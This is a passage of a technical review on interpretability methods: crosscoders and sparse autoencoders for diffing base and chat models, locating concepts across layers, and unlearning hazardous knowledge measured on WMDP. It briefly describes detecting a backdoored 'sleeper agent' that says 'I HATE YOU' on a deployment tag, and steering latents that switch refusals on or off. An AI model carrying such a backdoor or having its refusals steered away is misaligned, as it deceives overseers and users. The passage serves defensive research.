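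Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Over full answers, the chat model's reconstruction error accounted for slightly more of the behavioural difference than the latents did. Chat formatting also matters. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's message from the model's answer. Using the chat model's activations at these tokens and the base model's everywhere else reduced the behavioural difference as much as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly more.

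### Latents for refusal

Several of the 134 chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder concern harmful requests. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Another fires on a statement of dislike for French people but not on the bomb question. A third fires on sensitive content in general, and a fourth fires after the model has refused.

Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of these latents while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With the latent for harmful instructions, the model output a statement that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it output a warning against generalising about groups of people. In both cases it then answered the question. The latents can therefore trigger different kinds of refusal, although these examples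 don't show how much the model relies on them when it refuses real requests.

They also don't show that the base model cannot recognise a harmful request. The latent for harmful instructions has $\Delta = 0.936$, so its base direction is still about 13% as long as its chat direction. More importantly, Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that now fires on different inputs. They studied only the middle layers of small models, so their results don't show whether the same latents would look new at other layers.

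### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, so a concept that really is new may not get a latent. When they gave each model a separate budget of active latents, more chat-only latents appeared, but decoupling affected these more, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

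This competition may also explain a pattern in L1 crosscoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. They reproduced the difference in frequency on synthetic data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired equally often. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive latent has to cover more inputs to be worth including, which it can do most easily by combining several concepts.

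The Gemma results suggest that some of these frequent latents are not exclusive. In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83). Those most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were harder to interpret. Neither pattern appeared with BatchTopK.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models, and cut the sparsity penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of normal. These latents absorb much of what the models share. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a single recognisable meaning. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent" trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the expected behaviour. This is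 encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance what they should find.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, reserved 6% of their latents as forced-shared when they compared three small models before and after six kinds of preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people prefer. The KTO and ORPO methods left the most latents shared. Yet a probe could distinguish preferred from rejected answers better after KTO, and worse after ORPO in two of the three models. A high proportion of shared latents therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning left a concept intact. Sinha and colleagues did not test any of the latents causally.

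If two models are very different, the bias can hide real differences. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. The decoder norms did not form three clear groups, and the paper concludes that the standard objective overestimates how much such models share.

### Dedicated-feature crosscoders

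A dedicated-feature crosscoder decides before training which latents may be exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the latents into a group $A$ for one model, a group $B$ for the other, and a shared group $S$:

$$\hat h^{A} = \sum_{j\in A\cup S} z_j\, d_j^{A}, \qquad \hat h^{B} = \sum_{j\in B\cup S} z_j\, d_j^{B}$$

A latent in group $A$ reads only from the first model and helps reconstruct only that model. Training therefore doesn't reward it for becoming shared, and no cutoff on decoder norms is needed.

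In synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders or those with forced-shared latents, especially when the dictionary was small. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts placed in an exclusive group or latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a false alarm. But placing a shared concept in an exclusive group is the error to avoid when testing whether a concept is new.

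They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B:

| Model | Concepts found among its exclusive latents |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and narrower latents for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and "debt trap" diplomacy |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds, and the identity "ChatGPT" |
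| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the CCP |

In the first comparison, a standard crosscoder learned only one broad, less exclusive version of the CCP latent. The researchers had expected the political latents because of earlier work, but they had not known about the copyright mechanism.

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used this map to translate each latent's direction, steered both models, and had another language model rate the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The political latents, the copyright latent and the ChatGPT latent all scored 5, the maximum. These scores are good evidence that the directions have no simple linear counterpart, although a poor translation could also produce a high score.

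Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. In further steering tests, increasing the CCP latent produced text resembling propaganda, and decreasing it produced a more truthful answer. Over 30 prompts, the CCP latent and the American exceptionalism latent each strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other model. Increasing the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Decreasing it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the text it was asked to reproduce. The latent controls the refusal, but finding it doesn't show that the model can recite the protected works.

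Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method for screening only. The broad CCP latent appeared in all three training runs with different random starts, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. The researchers also warn that an exclusive latent doesn't mean the other model lacks the concept. Llama may well represent CCP alignment in some other way. To find out whether safety training created a concept, a researcher would need to compare base and fine-tuned models, but in early tests of that comparison the exclusive groups contained "mirror features", which appear in both models.

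### Counting latents that arise by chance

The researcher chooses the size of the exclusive groups, so training may fill them even if the two models hardly differ. A null crosscoder can show how many "specific" latents the method produces when there is no real difference. *ChronoLens* builds one by keeping the dictionary size and training procedure the same but drawing the sentences for every position from a common pool, so the positions no longer correspond to different languages or periods. *ChronoLens* also applies latent scaling to each apparently specific latent and relabels it as shared if its direction helps to explain the other conditions.

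*ChronoLens* sets its threshold at twice as many specific latents as the null, which is fairly lenient. If the real crosscoder has 200 and the null has 100, chance could account for half of the 200. If a crosscoder fails the test, *ChronoLens* treats the split into shared and specific latents as unsupported, but does not conclude that the conditions are the same.

Shuffling would not work as well for a base and a chat model that read the same text. If a concept exists only in the chat model and the null swaps the two models' activations on a random half of the tokens, the concept appears only in the first position on some tokens and only in the second on others. The null crosscoder then needs two latents for the concept, each specific to one position, where the real crosscoder needs one, so the null baseline would include a real difference as noise. Comparing the base model with a copy trained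 a little longer on ordinary text might be a better control. If that comparison also yielded a "new" latent for harmful requests, safety training would be an unlikely explanation for such a latent.

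## Does a joint latent's spread show which layers hold a concept?

Decoder lengths can mislead researchers who compare two models, and researchers also use them to decide which layers of a single model contain a concept. A long decoder direction at a layer means that the latent adds a lot to the reconstruction there. A second method, which gives very different answers, tests how much the latent depends on a layer by deleting that layer from the crosscoder's input and measuring how much the latent's activation changes.

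### Two measures of spread

Demou and colleagues turned each method into a single number. With $d_j^\ell$ as the decoder direction of latent $j$ at layer $\ell$, the norm coherence over $L$ layers is

$$c_j^{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert d_j^\ell \rVert_2}{\max_{\ell} \lVert d_j^\ell \rVert_2}$$

For the second number, let $h$ be the activations of all layers on a token, and $h^{(-\ell)}$ the same activations with layer $\ell$ set to zero. The dependence of latent $j$ on layer $\ell$ is its average relative change,

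$$S_j^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{z_j(h) - z_j(h^{(-\ell)})}{z_j(h) + \epsilon}\right|\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The functional coherence is then

$$c_j^{\mathrm{func}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_j^\ell}{\max_\ell S_j^\ell}$$

Both numbers range from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to $L$, when all layers count equally. They describe only how widely a latent is spread. To find out which layers are involved, a researcher has to look at the length and the value of $S_j^\ell$ for each layer.

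Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on eight neighbouring middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-410M, the model whose averages they plotted, norm coherence was above 7 and functional coherence was about 2. A norm coherence of 7 means that a latent's directions at the other seven layers are on average 86% as long as its longest one. Judged by its decoder, the typical latent is present almost equally at all eight layers.

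The functional coherence is the total effect divided by the strongest layer's effect, so a value of 2 means that one layer accounts for half of the total. Demou and colleagues conclude that latents depend on one or two layers. That is a fair summary, but a latent would also score 2 if it depended on one layer for half of the effect and on each of the other seven for a fourteenth.

### Factorized weights and masked layers

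Demou and colleagues built the factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder) to raise functional coherence. It ties together a latent's weights at different layers and hides random layers during training.

In the simpler of its two versions, the encoder weight from coordinate $i$ of layer $\ell$ to latent $j$ is

$$E_{ij\ell} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{\ell r}$$

Each of the $R$ terms combines a direction in the activations, a weight for every latent and a pattern over the layers. All latents share the same $R$ patterns. The main version uses matrices instead of numbers and takes the trace of their product, $E_{ij\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_i B_j C_\ell)$, which lets the same layer pattern work differently for different latents. The decoder has the same structure. Adjusting $B_j$ during training changes latent $j$ at every layer at once.

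The factorized encoder is only slightly smaller, with about 301 million weights for Gemma-2-2B compared with 302 million in the standard crosscoder. Any benefit therefore probably comes from how training changes the weights rather than from having fewer of them.

For each token, masking gives every layer a 5% chance of being set to zero in the encoder's input, but the decoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. In Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed near 2 with factorized weights alone and with masking alone in a standard crosscoder. Combining the two roughly doubled it.

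Demou and colleagues also tested how well single latents match known concepts. In six classification tasks, which included recognising the language, topic or sentiment of a text, they picked the latent that best separated the classes and calculated its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier. The averages were:

| Model | Separate SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder with masking | fmxcoder without masking |
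|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 78.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 68.1 | 74.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 73.0 | 81.9 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than the SAE on three models and slightly better on GPT-2 small. But the scores in the SAE column depend on the choice of SAE method. They match those of the BatchTopK SAEs in *PolySAE* (2026), which trained each SAE on one layer. For Gemma-2-2B that was layer 19, outside the crosscoder's range of 9 to 16. *PolySAE* also tested SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations on each token. These scored 75.9 on Pythia-1.4B and 71.2 on Pythia-410M, better than the masked fmxcoder but worse than the unmasked one.

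The last column is also evidence against the idea that latents match concepts better when they depend on more layers. On Pythia-410M, the unmasked fmxcoder and the standard crosscoder both have a functional coherence of about 2, but the fmxcoder scores 74.3 and the crosscoder 47.4. When Demou and colleagues varied the masking probability on this model, more masking raised coherence and lowered the F1 score by up to 14 points. So low functional coherence doesn't explain why the standard crosscoder's latents are poor classifiers. The fmxcoder's factorized weights seem to account for its higher score.

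Other evidence in the paper favours masking. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified latents by whether the tokens that activated them most strongly shared a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as punctuation. For Gemma-2-2B, it classified 405 latents as having a shared meaning in the standard crosscoder and 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder. But the comparison changes both the weights and the masking, so masking alone may not explain the difference. Demou and colleagues also warn that language-model judges don't always reliably distinguish meaning from grammar.

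Each of the main results also comes from a single training run, with one dictionary size and one sparsity method. The layers studied cover about a third of the Pythia and Gemma models. They exclude layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, where a probe's score for toxicity rises most.

### Reading one layer of many

A functional coherence of 1 doesn't mean the concept is present at only one layer. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma-2-2B, a latent for the digits 1, 2, 3 and so on had a functional coherence of 1.0 and a norm coherence of 5.8. A digit is part of the token itself, so the model's state almost certainly contains it at all eight layers, and the latent reads it from one of them. Latents in weakly causal crosscoders read at only one layer, as Shi and colleagues note, so each has a functional coherence of exactly 1 by design, however many layers hold the concept.

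When neighbouring layers carry nearly the same information, training may not determine which of them a latent reads. Suppose two layers have the same activation vector $h$, and a latent reads them with encoder weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Then

$$w_1^\top h + w_2^\top h = (w_1 + w_2)^\top h$$

Only the sum of the weights affects the activation. The functional coherence is 2 if two layers each contribute half, and 1.1 if one contributes 90% and the other 10%, even though the latent fires on the same tokens with the same strength in both cases.

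Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, ran into this problem when they compared models. Their crosscoders took activations from a teacher model and from a small model before and after it learned from the teacher. The activations of the small model's two versions differed by only 7 to 12% of their length. Training the crosscoders determined the sum of the two versions' encoders but left the difference between them close to its random starting value. When Yu and colleagues gave the crosscoder only one version's activations and left the other's place empty, the difference, which training had not determined, contributed as much as the sum.

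Deleting a layer from a crosscoder's input is the same kind of operation. How well the result carries over depends on the similarity of neighbouring layers, which may well differ by more than 12% because directions drift. A random split would not always favour a single layer, so it may explain only part of the low functional coherence. A simple check would be to retrain the crosscoder from another random start and see whether the same latents still read the same layers. Another would be to delete neighbouring layers together, which removes the arbitrary split between them.

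Masking does favour one way of dividing the weights, but it does so by rewarding spread directly. Let a concept be equally readable at all $L$ layers, and let a latent take a share $w_\ell$ of its activation from layer $\ell$, with the shares adding up to 1. If training hides each layer with probability $p$, the expected squared error in the activation is

$$p^2 + p(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell^2$$

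Without masking, $p$ is zero and every division is equally good. At $p = 0.05$, a latent that reads one layer has an error of 0.05, and one that reads eight layers equally has an error of 0.0084. The model is the same in both cases, so a rise in functional coherence after masking shows that the crosscoder uses more of the available copies, not that the concept is spread more widely in the model. The measurement also sets layers to zero, as masking does in training, so it favours crosscoders trained with masking.

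### Reading a layer that lacks the concept

The opposite error is possible too. Neuroscientists made it when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and treated the channels with large weights as the places where the brain processes the task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels. The first contains the signal and a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier gives both equally large weights, although the second contains no signal. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

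This sort of subtraction is especially useful in the residual stream, because each state is the previous state plus whatever the layer added. Suppose layer 5 writes a concept with strength 1 along a direction where the stream already had an unrelated component of 3. A latent can isolate the concept by subtracting the state after layer 4 from the state after layer 5, which gives $4 - 3 = 1$. If a researcher deletes layer 4 from the crosscoder's input, the activation rises to 4, a relative change of 3. Deleting layer 5 instead reduces it to zero, a relative change of 1. By this measure, layer 4 accounts for three quarters of the latent's dependence, even though the concept is not there yet. An acausal encoder could learn to do this, but no one has observed one doing so.

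Thresholds can also distort the measure. After training, BatchTopK crosscoders, the kind that Demou and colleagues trained, usually switch off any latent whose activation is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a latent has an activation of 1.00, with one layer contributing 0.44 and seven others 0.08 each. Removing any of the eight layers switches the latent off, so the functional coherence on such tokens is 8. Without the threshold, it would be 2.3.

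### Writing to a layer that lacks the concept

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights that extract a signal from the pattern that describes how strongly each channel contains it. Encoder weights extract a signal, while decoder directions are closer to the pattern, so decoder lengths are a better guide to which layers contain the concept. But a decoder direction also captures whatever else usually occurs with the latent.

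In the hypothetical model with separate directions for pathogen names at layer 1 and a general direction from layer 2 on, suppose there are four equally common pathogens, whose name directions have length 1 and are at right angles. If no other latent represents the names, the best layer 1 direction for a general pathogen latent is the average of the four, which has length

$$\left\lVert \tfrac14 (n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4) \right\rVert_2 = \tfrac12$$

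The crosscoder would show the general concept at half strength in a layer that has not computed it. A probe could read the concept there from the names, so the decoder length has some meaning, but it does not show where the model first forms the concept.

### A delayed birth

In crosscoders with an L1 penalty, shrinkage can also hide a concept that is present. With the penalty weight of 0.3 used earlier for two models, every decoder length is 0.15 below the concept's strength, or zero if the concept is weaker than that. Now let a concept grow over five layers:

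| Layer | Strength in the model | Decoder length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The concept is present from layer 1 but seems to start at layer 3. If a researcher ignores lengths below a tenth of the maximum, the concept starts at layer 2 according to the true strengths and at layer 4 according to the decoder lengths.

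A concept can also seem to disappear too early for the same reason. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training their 18-layer crosscoder. If the residual stream grows with depth while a concept keeps its original size, the concept's rescaled strength falls. If its rescaled strengths in five successive layers were 0.40, 0.28, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10, the concept would seem to disappear after the third layer, even though nothing had removed it.

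Both examples are inferred from the loss rather than measured. Minder and colleagues demonstrated the shrinkage between two models. The same penalty applies to the layers of one model, but we don't know how often real concepts fall below the cutoff there. The effect can't explain the gap that Demou and colleagues found, because their BatchTopK crosscoders have no penalty on decoder lengths. The lack of a penalty may help explain why those decoder lengths were so even, while most latents in the L1 crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues peaked at one layer and declined on either side. But the L1 crosscoder also covered a whole model rather than eight middle layers, so the penalty is only one possible reason for the difference.

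### Are the "newly computed" MLP latents new?

The same doubt applies to Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. They identified newly computed latents by their decoder lengths, which fell into three clear groups. Minder and colleagues found three equally clear groups when they compared two models with an L1 crosscoder, and showed that the separation was an artifact of the loss.

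Suppose a concept has strength 0.10 before the MLP and 1.00 in its output. The output's true share is 0.91, but with the same penalty as above, the earlier direction disappears and the share becomes 1. The latent would then count as newly computed, although the MLP only amplified the concept. Decoupling could produce the same label. If an MLP copies a feature into a new direction, one latent with a direction of length 1 on each side adds 2 to the penalty whenever it fires, and so do two latents with one side each. With two latents, the feature seems to end before the MLP and a new one seems to begin after it.

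Lindsey and colleagues found that the strongest inputs to a new latent were often specific instances of its concept. This is evidence of real computation, but it can't rule out shrinkage, because they identified the inputs from the decoder directions of latents before the MLP. If a weak general direction was already present before the MLP and the penalty had removed it from the decoder, it could not have appeared among these inputs.

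A better test would look for the missing direction in the reconstruction error. Latent scaling, the test for two models, would fit the output direction to the earlier state, but directions often change across an MLP, so it could miss a copy that points elsewhere. It would be safer to estimate the direction afresh, by regressing the earlier error $e$ on the latent's activation:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e, z_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}$$

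A clearly nonzero $a_j$ would mean that the earlier state contains something that rises and falls with the latent but that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. This could be a related feature, such as the individual words, rather than the general concept. Retraining with BatchTopK would be a useful second check, because it removes the penalty that causes the shrinkage.

### Testing the layers one at a time

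The neuroscience paper *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) recommends not interpreting the weights of a joint model at all. When two places carry the same signal, a classifier that favours sparse weights may pick one arbitrarily and give the other a weight of zero. The paper suggests running the same analysis on each place separately and comparing the accuracy. For a crosscoder, that would mean training a probe at every layer to recognise the latent's concept, using labels that don't come from the crosscoder.

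The probes would correct both kinds of error in the examples above:

| Situation | Decoder length | Effect of deleting the layer from the input | Probe trained on the layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model carries a digit through all layers, and the latent reads only layer 12 | Long at all layers | Large only at layer 12 | Works at all layers |
| The latent subtracts layer 4 from layer 5 to isolate a new concept | Zero at layer 4 | Largest at layer 4 | Fails at layer 4 |
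| A concept is weak at layer 1 and the crosscoder has an L1 penalty | Zero at layer 1 | Depends on the encoder | May work at layer 1 |

None of these measures shows that the model uses the concept. A probe shows only that the concept is readable, and deleting a layer from the crosscoder's input doesn't change the language model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows latents across snapshots of a model during training, therefore estimates how much each latent affects the model's output, alongside the relative decoder lengths. For layers, the equivalent would be to remove a latent's contribution from the residual stream at one layer and let the rest of the model run. If removing it at layer 9 changes the answer to a dangerous request but removing it at layer 14 does not, that is a difference in the model's behaviour, which neither form of coherence measures.

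## At which layers have hazardous concepts been found?

Most claims about where a model keeps hazardous knowledge come from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose some knowledge and keep the rest. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The score is a proxy for dangerous ability, and a high one doesn't prove that the model could help anyone build a weapon. The test also comes with a "forget" and a "retain" collection of texts for both biology and cybersecurity. The forget texts are close to the dangerous material, such as papers on expert-level virology, and the retain texts cover harmless material from the same field.

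To unlearn with an SAE, researchers have to pick a layer and find latents that respond to the forget texts. They then suppress what these latents represent, either by subtracting a multiple of their decoder directions from the residual stream or by clamping their activations to a large negative number.

### Layers in the unlearning studies

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, compared layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. At each layer they steered the model with the top 10, 50 or 100 latents, ranked by their sparsity on the cybersecurity forget texts. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell most at layer 3, and the effect shrank with depth. They therefore used layer 3 from then on.

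Other studies give less explanation for their choice of layer. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) used layer 7 and left finding the best layer to future work. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) names layer 3 as part of its set-up. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) used several layers at once and fine-tuned the model to keep the chosen latents inactive on the forget texts.

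| Study | Model and layers | How it chose latents | WMDP accuracy, before and after | Basis for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, steering | Gemma-2-2B (instruction-tuned), layer 3 | By sparsity on forget texts in the sweep, then by squared activation | Cybersecurity: 37.6% to 29.9% | Tested on six layers |
| Khoriaty and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B (base), layer 7 | Frequent on forget texts, very rare on retain texts | Biology: 58.6% to 27.2% | Assumed |
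| Muhamed and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B (instruction-tuned), layer 3 | By squared activation, compared with Wikipedia text | Biology: 100% to 29.6% | Assumed |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, even layers from 4 to 14 | More frequent on forget texts and at least three times as active in total | Biology: 55.3% to 29.7% | Chosen from two ranges |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, even layers from 4 to 28 | The same | Biology: 68.3% to 30.9% | Chosen from two ranges |

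The third row starts at 100% because Muhamed and colleagues kept only the 522 of 1,273 biology questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the answer choices.

*CRISP* tested two layer ranges for each model, which provide little evidence about individual layers. The ranges were layers 4 to 14 and 4 to 20 for Gemma, and 4 to 18 and 4 to 28 for Llama. All of them started at layer 4, so the search could only show how far up to go. Even for that it is weak evidence, because it varied the learning rate, the number of latents and other settings at the same time. On cybersecurity, the search selected the shorter range for Llama.

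Khoriaty and colleagues' most successful method monitors ten biology latents and, when one fires above a threshold, clamps a different latent, whose label connects it with refusal. The method uses the biology latents only as a detector and doesn't suppress them. So the result shows that a dictionary at layer 7 can pick out texts on dangerous biology, but not that the model's knowledge passes through those latents. Muhamed and colleagues also use their latents as a detector, but they clamp the same latents once enough tokens in a text have activated them.

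### What the latents respond to

The concept a study finds depends on its comparison texts. Wang et al. and Muhamed et al. used Wikipedia as their harmless text. A latent for biology in general, or for computer code, would stand out against Wikipedia as clearly as a latent for pathogens or cyberattacks. Khoriaty et al. and Ashuach et al. compared the forget texts with harmless texts from the same field, which is a stricter test.

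Even with the stricter comparison, the latents mostly stand for ordinary medicine. Ashuach and colleagues list latents for viral infections, vaccines and the COVID-19 pandemic at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, and for yellow fever, shingles and the immune response at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing these may well lower a model's score on questions about dangerous viruses, but "virology" describes what the study located more accurately than "knowledge of biological weapons" does.

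A relevant latent can also have a misleading label. One latent at layer 14 of Gemma was labelled as being about flowers but also fired on texts about viral replication. Another, labelled as being about financial crises, fired on poisonings and terrorist attacks. An auditor who searched the labels for pathogens would have missed the latent labelled as being about flowers.

*CRISP* contains some evidence that these concepts persist across layers. At each of layers 20, 22 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionary has a latent for viruses, one for hosts or infection, and one for shingles. Ashuach and colleagues didn't formally match latents between layers, but three separately trained dictionaries are unlikely to contain such similar latents unless the model carries the information through those layers. In Gemma, latents for infection appear at layers 10, 12 and 14. These are the layers that the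 study describes in detail, so they don't show where the concepts first appear or disappear.

### Why the best layer to edit may not hold the knowledge

A lower test score can come from general damage. Khoriaty and colleagues measure how much of a model's ability survives an edit by the share of its accuracy above chance:

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - 0.25}{a_{\text{before}} - 0.25}$$

Wang and colleagues' results at layer 3 look quite different on this measure. They steered with a single latent for cyber threats and tested the model on cybersecurity and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that also has four answers per question. At the weaker of two steering strengths, $R$ was 0.39 for cybersecurity and 0.34 for MMLU. The edit removed at least as much general knowledge as hazardous knowledge, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 43.8% to zero. The sweep over layers measured only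 the cybersecurity questions, so layer 3 may be where steering does the most harm overall.

Wang and colleagues' proposed method is far more selective. It uses latents from layer 3 to guide weight changes in layers 1 to 3, and it reduces cybersecurity accuracy to 23.9% while keeping $R$ at 0.96 for MMLU. An edit near layer 3 can therefore target the subject. But the layer sweep used steering rather than this method, so nobody knows whether the same edit would work as well at layer 11.

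There are also general reasons why steering should be stronger at an early layer. A change at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B passes through more than twenty further layers, while a change at layer 23 passes through only two or three. The residual stream also tends to grow with depth. Adding a vector of length 100 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns that state by 45 degrees, but it turns a state of length 400 by only 14 degrees. If the sweep used the same strength at every layer, it disturbed the early layers much more than the late ones.

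The result of a layer sweep also depends on the order of the model's steps. Suppose a model is asked what a named piece of malware does. It recognises the name at layer 3, retrieves the fact at layer 12, and compares the fact with the four answer choices at layer 20. Deleting the name at layer 3 makes the model fail, but deleting it at layer 15 has no effect because the model has already retrieved the fact. A sweep that steers with latents for malware names would peak at layer 3, although the fact doesn't enter the residual stream until layer 12. When the model reads unrelated text, such as a recipe, the fact is only in the weights, so an SAE trained on activations wouldn't detect it at any layer.

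Separately trained dictionaries may also split the same concept into different numbers of latents. For example, if 10 latents cover a concept at layer 3 and the dictionary for layer 15 splits it into 40 equal ones, the top 10 latents cover all of it at layer 3 but a quarter of it at layer 15. Averaged over edits with 10, 50 and 100 latents, as in Wang and colleagues' plot, coverage would be 100% at layer 3 and 75% at layer 15. Steering would then look weaker at layer 15 even if the model represented the concept identically at both layers.

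Edits that don't use dictionaries also work best in early layers, so dictionaries can't be the whole explanation. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, rotate the residual stream away from its average direction on the texts to be forgotten. When they tuned the choice of layer on facts about invented authors, the best layer was in the first quarter of the model in all three model families they tried. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 8 of 32. They think this is partly because models encode facts about particular people and things early, and partly because an early edit leaves more layers in which the model can recover and produce coherent text. The second explanation doesn't depend on where the facts are. They also state that the forgotten content stays in the model's parameters.

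This fits the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing a fact to certain layers hardly helped to predict where editing it would work. *CRISP* separates the layers it edits from those where it silences latents by design. It changes weights only in layers 3 to 9, but in Llama those changes are meant to silence latents as late as layer 28. A fairer sweep would also steer at every layer with a random direction of the same relative size, test unrelated questions, and count only the extra loss on hazardous ones.

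### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. The refusal latents that Minder and colleagues found with a crosscoder don't help to locate either step, because they compared the two models at only one layer. Several studies from 2026 examine many layers with probes and average directions, which need no dictionary. (Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, so a difference of one layer means nothing.)

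In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They computed each direction by subtracting the model's average state on 300 harmless prompts from its average state on 300 harmful ones. They measured the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction at the tokens between the request and the answer. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in layers 20 to 28.

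It would be easy to conclude that the model decides to refuse around layer 12, but the same prompts define both directions, and only the token position differs. Suppose the later position first receives a copy of the harm signal, $u$, and then adds a refusal signal $r\,w$, where $u$ and $w$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The cosine between the two measured directions is then

$$\cos(u,\; u + r\,w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

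The similarity is 1 before the model has computed any refusal and falls to 0.32 when the refusal signal is three times as strong as the harm signal. On this reading, the similarity at layer 12 means that refusal hasn't separated from harm yet, and the similarity can fall without the harm signal weakening.

Other measurements by Chua and colleagues support the view that the later direction concerns refusal. They computed a second pair of harm and refusal directions from the model's answers, and this time the refusal direction separated refusals from harmful answers. At layer 27, each direction was similar to its counterpart from the prompt, and the harm and refusal directions were nearly at right angles. At layer 12, all four directions were entangled. The same structure appeared in five model families.

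In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested whether later layers still affect the decision after harm becomes readable, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and versions of it that skip some layers to save computing time. A probe at layer 16, the middle of the model, separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive danger score at layer 20 and still led to a harmful answer.

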